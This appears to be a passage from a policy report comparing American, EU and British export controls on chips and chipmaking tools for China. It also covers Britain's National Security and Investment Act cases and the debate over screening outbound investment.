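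The exemption depends on where the tool is shipped from. ASML would need an American licence to ship a listed machine to China from a warehouse in Singapore, but needs only a Dutch one to ship it from the Netherlands. In early 2024 ASML was threatening to move operations out of the Netherlands. The rule made that less attractive, so Dutch ministers had reason to welcome it.

### From one common list to many

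Russia can block changes to the Wassenaar lists, so since 2024 like-minded governments have added items to their own lists. This was awkward for the EU, whose members share one dual-use list. Changes to that list have to reflect commitments that the members have accepted internationally, mostly in bodies that decide by consensus, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar could keep an item off the EU's list as well.

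In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU's control list without waiting for Wassenaar, provided that member states confirmed they had accepted a commitment to control them. Member states confirmed such commitments in May 2025, and the EU then created a separate group of entries, the "500 series", which included chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the American measure of speed) of at least 6,000. The members accepted more commitments in April 2026, and the resulting update took effect on 20 November 2026. According to National Law Review, it covers chips designed for data centres that have a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

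The two lower figures are the same as the American ones. Four Nvidia chips show how close the lists now are, and where they still differ:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Does the US require a licence for China? | On the EU's 2025 list? | On the EU's November 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes | No | No |
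| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Yes, by letter to Nvidia | No | No |

A company in Frankfurt that sells its used A100s to a buyer in Shenzhen now needs a German licence. It already needed an American one, and few AI chips are made in Europe, so the chip entries may not stop many sales that were legal before. They mainly give European customs officers and prosecutors a law of their own to enforce.

The tool entries matter more, because Europe makes the tools. The November update added equipment for coating and developing wafers for extreme ultraviolet lithography, for inspecting the masks that carry the chip's pattern, and for depositing very thin layers of molybdenum or ruthenium, as well as two types of machine for cleaning single wafers. A toolmaker can no longer avoid these controls by exporting from an EU country that has no national list. But national authorities still decide on each licence,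 so Germany could refuse a sale that another member would allow.

### Rewards for matching controls

Washington rewards governments that adopt the same controls by easing its licensing rules for exports to their countries. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which covers quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and the know-how for the newest transistors. BIS publishes a table of the countries that have adopted equivalent rules for each item, and exporters can send the item to those countries without a licence. Britain was among the first to qualify, so an American firm can send a controlled refrigerator to a laboratory in Glasgow without applying for a licence.

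The exception applies item by item. A country that controls quantum computers but not the transistor know-how qualifies only for the computers, which gives it a reason to adopt the next US control too. The benefit is modest. Recipients mainly save time, because BIS would probably have approved most sales to close allies anyway.

Britain and Australia have received more through AUKUS, their 2021 defence pact with the United States. In April 2024 BIS removed most of its remaining licence requirements for the two countries, giving them nearly the same treatment as Canada. In September the State Department, which licenses arms exports, began letting approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange most defence goods and know-how without separate licences.

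Congress required the two allies to have export controls comparable to America's before they could receive the State Department's exemption. In 2024 Australia passed a law that made it an offence, with exceptions, to share controlled know-how with many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, which is close to the American doctrine of deemed exports. The prospect of easier defence trade had led Australia to restrict what its laboratories could show their own foreign staff, which goes much further than adding a machine to a control list.

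### Threats, and the MATCH Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also make trade harder. In November 2026 it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with, among other things, a lower status in the American export-control system. It can raise a country's status too, as it did four months earlier when it gave the United Arab Emirates "enhanced favorable treatment".

These threats leave the administration free to decide when to act. Many members of Congress think it has been too patient with the Dutch and the Japanese, and have proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in April 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*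 (2026), and it would start a clock on the day the bill became law:

- **Within 90 days**, several departments would identify the "chokepoint" tools that deserve controls, considering whether China or another hostile country already makes comparable ones in quantity. They would also identify the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
- **Within 120 days**, they would report to Congress on their talks with the allies that make such tools.
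- **Within 240 days**, they would either certify that all these allies had matched the American controls or name those that had not. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
- **After that**, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on tools from the countries named. It could lift them once a country complied, and would have to restore them if the country later weakened its rules.

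The bill before Congress would let an ally choose the legal form of its controls, as long as they had "the same practical effect". The committee's text would let Washington control foreign goods with any American content, and the law would expire after five years. A Senate version gave allies a deadline of 150 days, with an extension of up to 90. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April that the bill would ban sales to any Chinese buyer of immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water. The main targets are the Netherlands and Japan, and Britain would face the deadline only if its companies made something on the bill's chokepoint list.

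In August the White House opposed the MATCH Act, according to Semafor. Congress has become keener on controls since the November scandal in which Jensen Huang lost his job as head of Nvidia for 11 days. In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to unnamed people close to the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law, but the final text is not yet public. Negotiators have reportedly softened one provision, so that allied companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. An earlier draft would have banned them from doing so.

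The Dutch government objects to the whole approach. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, telling parliament on 26 November: "We will not simply be told what to do." He said the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the act. Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in such disputes, but it was relaying a Politico report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

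The objection is partly financial. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The bill could also undermine its own aims, because a ban would give more customers to Chinese toolmakers, whose share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and its factories could not expand that output without new DUV machines.

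Šefčovič also said there was no leakage from Europe. That is hard to accept while ASML can service machines in factories that make advanced chips. But the Dutch can fairly ask why they should give up sales when Washington has licensed the H200 for China and, as ChinaTalk noted in June, had not substantially updated its own tool controls since December 2024. Supporters of the bill would answer that it removes this problem, because no president could then relax American tool controls without Congress.

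### A London data centre

Britain is exempt from the tool rule, qualifies for the licence exception and belongs to AUKUS, but American law can still restrict what a British company does with equipment in its own building.

Suppose a British operator buys 1,500 Nvidia H200s for a data centre in London. The chips need no American licence to come to Britain. A year later, the operator agrees to rent 800 of them to a company that has a parent in Beijing and wants to train a language model. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, above the 12 million limit in BIS's November 2026 rule, so the operator needs a licence from Washington before it gives the customer access. The chips are also more than half of the site's capacity, so by BIS's reading of its 2023 rule such a deal has needed a licence for three years.

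US export controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border and no American is involved, because American jurisdiction stays with the chip. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but from an American design and on American equipment, and a change in the chip's use counts as a transfer. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), A&O Shearman notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its direct product rule for advanced chips when it abolished the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the licence requirement applies no matter who first exported the chips.

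None of Britain's privileges helps the operator. The December 2024 exemption covers chipmaking tools. The licence exception and AUKUS make it easier to send items to Britain, but the duties attached to those items still apply after they arrive. The operator would probably first come across the rule in its contract with the supplier, who must tell buyers that some later uses need BIS's permission.

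BIS can punish a breach without a British court by putting the operator on the Entity List. Nvidia and its resellers would then need a licence to supply the company, and a data centre that cannot replace its chips soon loses its customers.

Britain has resisted American controls on its companies before. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American controls to equipment that foreign companies made with American technology, to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. John Brown, an engineering firm in Clydebank, had a contract to supply turbines based on a General Electric design. Margaret Thatcher's government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order the firm to ignore the American ban, and it shipped the turbines. Washington penalised John Brown, but Reagan lifted the controls that November after talks with the allies. The act is still in force, and ministers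 could use it to forbid the London operator to comply with BIS, but they could not make Nvidia sell the operator any more chips.

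## What does Britain already control?

Two sets of British rules affect dealings with China. Export law, based on the Export Control Act 2002, restricts which goods and know-how may leave the country. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) lets ministers stop somebody from acquiring a sensitive firm or technology in Britain. Neither covers everything that American law does. For example, the London data centre would need Washington's permission to rent 800 chips to its Chinese customer, but no British licence.

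### The law and the lists

The Export Control Act 2002 replaced emergency powers that Parliament passed in 1939 and governments used for six decades. It allows ministers to control exports, and the Export Control Order 2008 contains many of the prohibitions. The main list of dual-use items is in an EU regulation that Britain kept in its own law after Brexit. In Northern Ireland, however, the EU's current list applies directly under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement on Northern Ireland's trade.

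The act also sets out which harms justify a control. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes one as damage to the national security of Britain or "any other friendly State". Ministers can therefore control an item because it might endanger American forces in the Pacific, even if it poses no direct threat to Britain. Their regulations take effect unless Parliament objects, and do not need the consent of other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

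Exporting a listed item without a licence is a crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years. National Law Review notes that most cases end in a financial settlement with HM Revenue and Customs, the tax and customs authority.

### How ECJU decides

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) brings together officials from the business department, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Suppose a company near Oxford wants to sell a laboratory in Hefei a refrigerator for quantum experiments, powerful enough to be on the list. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes what would happen:

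1. The company applies online, giving the refrigerator's technical specifications, the name of the user and the intended use.
2. An intelligence team makes additional checks, and engineers confirm whether the machine matches an entry on the list.
3. The Foreign Office considers whether the buyer might divert the machine or use it for repression. The Ministry of Defence considers whether it could be used against British or allied forces. Other bodies advise on nuclear, chemical, communications and computing questions.
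4. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss it. The business secretary is responsible for the decision, and the company can appeal.

Officials judge each case against eight published criteria. For the Hefei sale, the most important criteria would probably be the security of Britain and its allies and the risk of diversion. The criteria contain no presumption that a licence for China will be refused. In the US, by contrast, BIS normally refused to license advanced chips for China until 2026.

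ECJU received 14,849 applications for standard individual licences in 2025, and the government admits that it missed its processing targets for the year as a whole.

### Military use in China

One group of Britain's end-use controls deals with weapons of mass destruction. Another, the military end-use control, applies to countries under an arms embargo.

Britain has had a partial arms embargo on China since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but its military end-use control did not apply to China until May 2022. Before then, the control covered only items that would become part of a weapon or help to make, test or maintain one. When ministers added China, they also widened the control, through Article 12a of the 2008 order, to cover use by armed forces, police and security services, and by organisations working for them. Ordinary servers for a police surveillance centre in Xinjiang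 could therefore now need a licence. Ministers exempted food, clothing, medical supplies and other consumer goods.

The control normally begins when the government warns the exporter that the goods are, or may be, meant for military use. If the goods have already reached the border, officials detain them. The exporter can then apply for a licence, which the government often refuses, or take the goods back, according to Mondaq's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026). Since 13 May 2026 ministers have had a similar power over unlisted goods that might pass through a third country to a country under British sanctions, such as Russia. They could use it to stop a shipment to a trader in Hong Kong, although Hong Kong is not under such sanctions.

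These powers are much narrower than the American rule on Chinese chip factories. Suppose a British firm makes a vacuum pump that has no American parts or know-how and is not on any control list. It wants to send the pump to a Chinese factory that makes 7-nanometre chips. An American supplier would need a licence for that customer whatever the chips were for. The British firm needs one only if ministers suspect a link to the military or to weapons of mass destruction, and the American government says exporters cannot get evidence of such a link in China.

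### Know-how and universities

British export law controls know-how in much the same way as goods. For know-how, the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) generally covers only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance.

An engineer in Bristol doesn't need a licence to email a colleague in Shanghai a general explanation of how plasma etches silicon, because that is textbook material. If the email gives the gas mixture and timing for a step in making gate-all-around transistors, the engineer does need one, because the entry for those transistors covers "process recipes". The entry doesn't cover maintenance know-how or process design kits, the files a factory gives chip designers so that their designs suit its machines. A Chinese design firm can still get those kits without a British licence.

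The licence requirement covers emails and laptops, as well as files on a server that people abroad can open and technical details read out over the telephone. It generally does not cover conversations in a meeting room or technical help, such as training a customer's staff. An American engineer needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, but a British engineer who takes no controlled documents or files usually does not.

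A striking example of this gap came from the armed forces in October 2022, when the Ministry of Defence said that China had recruited up to 30 former British military pilots to train its own. Officials acknowledged that the recruitment broke no law at the time, although the government clearly saw it as a threat. The National Security Act 2023 has since widened the offences that might apply to such cases, but it covers espionage and foreign interference and does not set up licensing for engineers.

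Besides the exemptions for published results and basic research, universities have some protection from the 2002 act, which forbids ministers to restrict ordinary scientific communication more than necessary. Changes to the list can still affect laboratories that work with industry. The University of Manchester's *Changes to Export Control Regulations* (January 2026) asked researchers to review their own projects and those of visitors and students, especially any they had previously judged to be outside the controls.

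Britain has no deemed export rule, but its visa checks partly make up for this. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office runs, many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects need a security certificate before they can get a visa. Chinese citizens need one, but Americans and EU citizens do not. The scheme checks a person once, before arrival, whereas the American rule applies to each release of controlled know-how to a foreign employee. The British scheme is much simpler for a laboratory to follow, but it cannot easily deal with a researcher who changes project two years later.

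### New entries since 2024

Britain's first large set of controls outside Wassenaar took effect in April 2024. Besides quantum computers, the regulations, whose text is in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, require a licence to send these items to any country:

- **Etching machines.** One type removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, which helps to make gate-all-around transistors. The other combines pulsed power, very fast gas valves and a wafer holder with at least 20 separate temperature zones.
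- **Microscopes for copying chips.** These electron microscopes photograph a chip so precisely that software can reconstruct its layout. The software needs a licence too.
- **Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography.**
- **Very pure silicon and germanium.** Some isotopes behave like tiny magnets that disturb qubits, so quantum researchers want material without them.
- **AI chips** above a certain speed.

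The business department did not consult companies beforehand. It said the threat was too significant and no other policy would achieve the same result. It expected the new controls to affect a small number of companies, mostly in the quantum sector.

Britain's entry for AI chips covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 6,000 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Britain adopted this link-speed test six months after BIS had dropped it for failing to cover chips like the H800. The H800's TPP of 15,832 was more than twice the British threshold, but its links and its connection to the rest of the computer together reached only about 530 gigabytes per second, so the entry did not cover it.

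Britain probably lost little by this, because American law already stopped Nvidia's sales. Still, the entry could not have covered the chip that DeepSeek used to train V3. The government changed the entry's technical parameters in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The UK Continues To Expand Its Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2025), and the December 2025 list identifies the entry only by its TPP threshold.

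That December the government moved most of these entries into a "500 series" with the same numbers as the EU's. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) says this was to keep the lists in Great Britain and Northern Ireland the same. The government also added lithography and deposition machines, equipment for growing crystal layers, and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a lithography mask.

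The next update is the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/1150). Ministers laid them before Parliament on 3 November 2026, and they take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of the official announcement. The first version of the notice, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), said the changes would cover chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, as part of Britain's "wider international commitments". Neither notice gives performance thresholds.

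The EU's update of 20 November 2026 added items in the same three fields. Britain aligned its list with the EU's a year earlier and has probably done so again. That would lower the threshold for data-centre chips to a TPP of 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The EU's update applies in Northern Ireland, so a company in Belfast has needed a licence since 20 November to sell used Nvidia A100s to a buyer in Shenzhen, while a company in Leeds did not need one under the December 2025 list.

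### Where the British rules are narrower

The December 2025 list, which the new regulations amend, differs from the American rules in these ways:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips for China | Licence from a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip is dense enough | Licence from a TPP of 6,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence | No entry among the additions of 2024 and 2025 |
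| Unlisted goods for advanced Chinese chip factories | Licence | Licence only if there is a link to the military or to weapons of mass destruction |
| Renting chips to Chinese firms | Licence above 12 million TPP at one data centre | No control |
| Citizens helping Chinese factories make advanced chips | Licence | Generally no control, unless they send or carry controlled know-how |
| Goods made abroad with the country's technology | Often controlled | Not controlled for that reason |

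The new regulations may have changed the first two rows. The other four concern the reach of the law, which adding items to a list would not change.

Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, shows how much difference the first and last rows could make. Its Bow processor, launched in 2022, can do 350 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 5,600. That is below the British threshold but above the American one. American law can apply to a sale of the Bow to China because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan on American equipment. In November 2023 Graphcore said it would close most of its Chinese operation because of the American rules. Britain did not yet control such chips, and the entry it added in April 2024 would not have covered the Bow.

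The British list is broader in one respect, because its new entries require a licence for every destination, though exporters can often use an open licence for friendly countries. In June 2026 ECJU extended its open licence for dual-use items to South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay. According to National Law Review, ECJU had found that it consistently approved exports to those countries and that the risk was low. Five months later BIS put Singapore among the countries with a higher than normal risk that chips would be diverted. The two governments differ on which countries are risky, although the open licence leaves out some items and BIS was looking only at chips.

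### Licences refused, and sales that nobody attempts

The Export Control Joint Unit refused 600 standard individual licences in 2024, almost twice the average of 304 a year between 2008 and 2023, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025). Most of them were for China, so China alone accounted for more than 300 refusals, about as many as Britain used to issue for all countries in a year.

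Refusals are still unusual overall. In 2024 they made up 5% of decisions, so ECJU issued about 11,400 licences. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* records 2,594 licences issued and 110 refused, or 4%, for all destinations in the first quarter of 2026. The rate for China must be higher, because it could match the 5% average for 2024 only if more than half of all applications were for China. That is very unlikely, since Britain exports controlled goods all over the world.

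The value of licences is a poor guide to policy. It rose from £70.3 billion to £143 billion in 2024, but one exporter of information security equipment accounted for £46.9 billion of that with 54 licences.

Companies also give up some sales without applying for a licence, and counts of refusals leave these out. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone, would not sell Alibaba its most powerful designs, the Neoverse V series for data centres. Arm had reportedly concluded that neither London nor Washington would license their export to China. Alibaba had already used the less powerful N series in its own server chip.

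The rule responsible was probably an old Wassenaar entry, 3E002, which covers know-how for processor cores that can produce more than four 64-bit results per clock cycle. The N2 design has two 128-bit vector units, each holding two 64-bit numbers, so it produces four results per cycle, exactly at the limit. The V1 has two 256-bit units and produces eight. Arm could therefore sell the N2 to Alibaba freely but had to ask permission to sell the V1, although both do the same kind of work.

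This happened 16 months before Britain's first national chip controls, so the earlier rules can have an effect if the item is a design and the designer is careful. Arm also develops processors in Texas, so American law was a factor too, and outsiders cannot tell which government's likely refusal mattered more.

### The National Security and Investment Act

Export law would not stop a Chinese company from buying Arm's British rivals and keeping their engineers in Britain. Ministers deal with that risk through the National Security and Investment Act, which came into force in January 2022.

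The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lists 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, computing hardware, quantum technologies and defence. Anyone who wants to take a stake of more than 25% in a company active in one of them must notify the Investment Security Unit and get approval first. The same applies when an existing owner raises its stake past 50% or 75%. The rules cover buyers of any nationality, including British ones. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void, and the buyer can face a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

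Ministers have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or "call it in" for a full assessment, which can take another 75 working days, or longer by agreement. They can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, including those in other industries and smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence. They must do so within six months of learning about the deal, and generally within five years of its completion. After the assessment, they can clear the deal, impose conditions, block it or order the buyer to sell.

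The act also covers assets, such as land, machines, designs and software. People who buy or license an asset do not have to notify the government, but ministers can call in the deal for review. The NSI Act can therefore apply to a technology transfer even if the technology is not on an export list.

Ministers have used these powers several times over chips and quantum technology:

| Date of decision | Buyer | What it wanted or had bought | Decision |
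|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Beijing Infinite Vision Technology | A licence to use the University of Manchester's vision-sensor designs | Blocked |
| August 2022 | Super Orange, Hong Kong | Pulsic, a Bristol maker of chip-design software | Blocked |
| November 2022 | Nexperia, a Dutch firm with a Chinese owner | Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales | Ordered to sell 86% |
| December 2022 | SiLight, Shanghai | HiLight Research, a designer of optical chips | Blocked |
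| November 2024 | FTDI Holding, which has Chinese owners | FTDI, a Glasgow chip designer | Ordered to sell 80.2% |
| September 2025 | IonQ, United States | Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing firm | Allowed with conditions |

### Manchester, Newport and Oxford

The Manchester case was the first deal that ministers blocked under the act, though it did not involve the purchase of a company. The university's sensor has a tiny processor in each of its 65,536 pixels, so it can analyse a scene as it records it, at up to 100,000 frames per second, whereas an ordinary camera sends every image to a separate processor. That would help a factory robot, or help a drone to steer or find a target. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, decided that the buyer could use the technology to build defence capabilities that might threaten Britain. Under the NSI Act, a possible risk to national security was enough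 to block the deal, whereas under export law officials would have needed a matching list entry or a reason to suspect a particular military use.

The Newport case was more contentious. Nexperia took full control of the factory in July 2021, before the act was in force, but the act let ministers review deals completed since November 2020. The factory mostly made simple chips that control electric power, for cars and other products. Ministers worried that it might return to compound semiconductors, which combine elements such as gallium and nitrogen and are useful in radar. It had worked on them before, and it sits in a cluster of Welsh companies that specialise in them. Nexperia said it had offered to stay out of compound semiconductors and to give the government a role in running the site. Ministers ordered it to sell anyway, and the American company Vishay bought the factory for $177 million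 in a deal completed in March 2024.

The government based its case against Nexperia on a possible future use of the site and published little evidence. But an offer to stay out of a technology is hard to enforce for decades, and Britain has few chip factories to lose. The timing of the decision was harder to defend, since the order came 16 months after a purchase that ministers had known about from the start and at first declined to stop.

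In June 2025 IonQ, a listed quantum computing company from Maryland, agreed to pay about $1.1 billion for Oxford Ionics, an Oxford University spin-out that uses charged atoms trapped on ordinary silicon chips as qubits. Ministers allowed the purchase in September, with conditions meant to keep the firm's hardware and expertise in Britain. The aim was probably to prevent a useful industry from moving abroad, since ministers are unlikely to have feared that the United States, an ally, would use the machines against British forces. An export licence could not do this, because people and investment can move to Maryland without taking a controlled machine with them.

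### More notifications, and new sectors

The Investment Security Unit received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before and 906 the year before that. Most are harmless, and in 2024/25 ministers called in fewer than one in twenty of the deals they reviewed. They made 17 final orders that year, nearly all of which imposed conditions without blocking the deal. Companies have complained for years that they must notify even when they only move a subsidiary within the group.

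In July 2025 the government said it would drop the requirement for some of these internal reorganisations, and it began consulting on the 17 areas. It proposed separate categories for semiconductors and critical minerals, and a new one for water. It announced the resulting changes in March 2026. A semiconductor category is overdue, because the original rules split chips between "advanced materials" and "computing hardware", so a firm like Newport Wafer Fab had to read two long definitions to find out whether its buyer needed approval.

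## Does Britain restrict its own investors in China?

Britain has no rule aimed at its own investors in Chinese technology. A London fund with no American owners, managers or money can buy into a Chinese chip designer without asking the government or telling it afterwards. According to Freshfields' *UK decides to reboot investment screening* (2026), a Commons committee was asking in March 2026 whether Britain should introduce screening of outbound investment. There is no public sign that ministers have done so since.

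Two broader laws set some limits. Britain used its sanctions powers to ban most new British investment in Russia in July 2022. It has also used them to freeze the assets of several Chinese companies for supplying Russia's war effort, so nobody in Britain may fund those companies. Parliament passed the NSI Act mainly to deal with purchases in Britain, but it also covers some purchases abroad.

### When the NSI Act applies abroad

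Ministers can review a British purchase of a foreign company only if the buyer gains enough control and the company has a link to Britain, according to the UK Government's *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions*. The control test is the same as for purchases in Britain, so even a small stake can count if it brings influence over the company. To have a link, the company must do business or research in Britain, or supply goods or services to people there. Having British investors, buying from British suppliers or listing shares in London is not normally enough.

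If a wholly British fund bought 5% of an AI company in Hangzhou and gained the right to appoint a director, the board seat might give it enough influence for ministers to review the deal. But they could not review it if the company sold only in China, because it would have no link to Britain. Selling customer-service software to a shop in Leeds would be enough of a link.

That makes the act a poor tool for controlling outbound investment. It would not cover a Chinese company that worked only for the Chinese army, but it could cover a much less worrying company that had British customers.

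The act works better when a British company puts its own know-how into a foreign venture. In one of the government's examples, a British firm plans to give a foreign business access to its sensitive designs and expertise through a joint venture. Ministers could call in that deal, although the firm would not have to notify them. Arm did something similar in 2018, before the act existed, when it sold 51% of its Chinese business to Chinese investors for $775 million. Two years later Arm tried to remove the venture's chief executive, who refused to go and stayed in charge until 2022. Ministers could probably review such a deal now.

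Ministers recently blocked a deal in which a Chinese-backed materials company and a planned joint venture would have acquired assets from Versarien, a British graphene firm. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that ministers made nine final orders in the year to March 2026 and that this was the only deal they prohibited. British buyers were involved in 52% of the deals called in for review that year, and Chinese buyers in 30%; some deals had buyers from several countries. The law therefore already lets ministers intervene in deals by British investors, but not in most of the deals that worry Washington.

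### What the Sunak government promised

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders, including Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, agreed that measures on outbound investment "could be important" alongside export controls and inbound screening. They did not commit to any outbound measures.

Sunak and President Biden went slightly further on 8 June in the UK Government's *The Atlantic Declaration*, sharing an objective of stopping their companies' money and expertise from helping "countries of concern" improve their military and intelligence capabilities. The United States was already developing controls, while Britain promised to consult businesses and investors "swiftly" to build up evidence. Each country would act on its own timetable.

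The UK Government's *Addressing the national security risks posed by certain types of outbound investment* (2023) gave the job to the business department but set no deadline and named no technologies. When Biden signed his order on 9 August, Sunak's spokesperson said that Britain would "consider these new measures closely" while it continued to assess the risks, according to *UK considers response to U.S ban on tech investments in China*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. In late September the government still had no policy position, according to *Our response to the proposed implementation of the US Outbound Investment Programme* (2023) by TheCityUK, which lobbies for Britain's financial industry.

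The next announcement came on 18 April 2024, from Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister. Dowden said that a "very small proportion" of outbound investments could pose a security risk, as Clifford Chance's *The UK Government is considering national security screening of outbound investments* (2024) records. The UK Government's *Deputy Prime Minister to boost economic defences against threats* lists what would follow:

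- a team in the business department to study the risks;
- updated security advice for companies;
- guidance on using existing powers;
- an assessment of whether the government needed new ones.

The government promised to gather evidence and set up a team to do it ten months later. Only the guidance on existing powers came quickly. On 21 May 2024 the government added a passage on outward investment to its guidance on the NSI Act. The passage clarified the existing position and introduced no new restrictions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Government Publishes Updated Guidance* (2024).

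The White House (2024) reported around the same time that officials from the two countries had reviewed progress on their "inbound and outbound investment screening". Britain had little outbound screening at the time. On 22 May Sunak called a general election, which the Conservatives lost, and no government appears to have published the review's findings.

### Labour's position

Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024 and promised an audit of Britain's relations with China. The China Strategic Risks Institute, a research group, proposed that the audit cover British investment in China's advanced technology sectors.

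The government finished the audit in June 2025 and published only a summary, in its national security strategy. *UK seeks 'trade and investment relationship' with China despite spying risk* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the strategy said Chinese spying and interference had increased, but that Britain would still seek trade and investment with China to help its economy grow. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told MPs that not engaging with China was "no choice at all".

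In November 2025 the Commons business committee called Britain's economic security policy a patchwork of strategies without a single legal framework. Paul, Weiss' *UK Parliament Calls for a New Approach to Economic Security* explains that the committee compared British policy with the American system, which includes tools for outbound investment. The changes to the NSI Act that the government announced in March 2026 concerned which businesses in Britain need protection, and Freshfields' detailed list of them includes nothing on outbound investment.

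Ministers and officials defended their approach before the same committee on 30 June. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested a traffic-light system to tell companies which dealings with China were safe. Chris Bryant, the trade minister, said this "might be useful, but it might be unachievable", because risks change and the government would not want to publicise some of them. Kate Joseph, a senior official, said it made more sense to decide case by case than to judge whole sectors. No MP at that Business and Trade Committee hearing asked about British investment in China.

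Joseph's argument matters for outbound rules, though nobody applied it to them. The American programme works by category, with no case-by-case review, so officials who agree with Joseph would find it hard to copy.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and his government does not appear to have taken a public position on outbound investment. RUSI calls the government "sovereignty-minded" and says it is unclear which capabilities it will decide Britain must control. That question mainly concerns foreigners buying British assets, and a government could restrict those purchases while doing little to limit British investment in China.

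Contact with Beijing has continued. On 8 October John Healey, the chancellor, spoke by video with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, who asked for closer economic and financial cooperation, according to Global Times' *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so its account is more reliable on what Beijing wants than on what Healey agreed to.

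### The Commons committee's inquiry

The business committee opened its inquiry into China and the British economy in early 2026. It asked for evidence on whether Britain should strengthen its screening of inbound investment and whether it should introduce a regime for outbound investment. Business was well represented in the evidence. The China-Britain Business Council's *Call for Evidence* (2026) says its roughly 300 member companies include half of the FTSE 100 by market value.

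Outbound investment then got little attention. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that at a hearing on 19 May, Joshua Reynolds, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether much British investment went to China. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute replied, "A little bit, yes," and added that most of it went through Hong Kong. The next question was about Chinese investment in Britain.

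The panel spent much longer on Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics chips. Canyon Bridge, the Chinese-backed fund that President Trump had stopped from buying Lattice Semiconductor, bought Imagination in 2017 instead. Ron Black, Imagination's former chief executive, testified that the Chinese state investor behind the fund asked him, at a private meeting it had arranged in a Beijing tea house, to transfer the British engineers' knowledge to engineers in China and then lay off the British ones. Black refused and later lost his job.

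Black's evidence comes from one side of a dispute, though he also took the dispute to an employment tribunal. His account explains why MPs worry more about Chinese buyers than about British investors in China. A company's owner can order its engineers to hand over what they know, whereas a London fund with 5% of a Chinese start-up has no British engineers to instruct. The fund might still help the start-up to grow, which is Washington's concern.

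The renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *China and the UK economy* on 2 November 2026. The report criticises ministers for re-engaging with Beijing without a strategy. It proposes a "red zone" of capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies, which would be off limits to Chinese trade and investment. It also recommends stronger powers to keep foreign ownership of strategic British assets under review.

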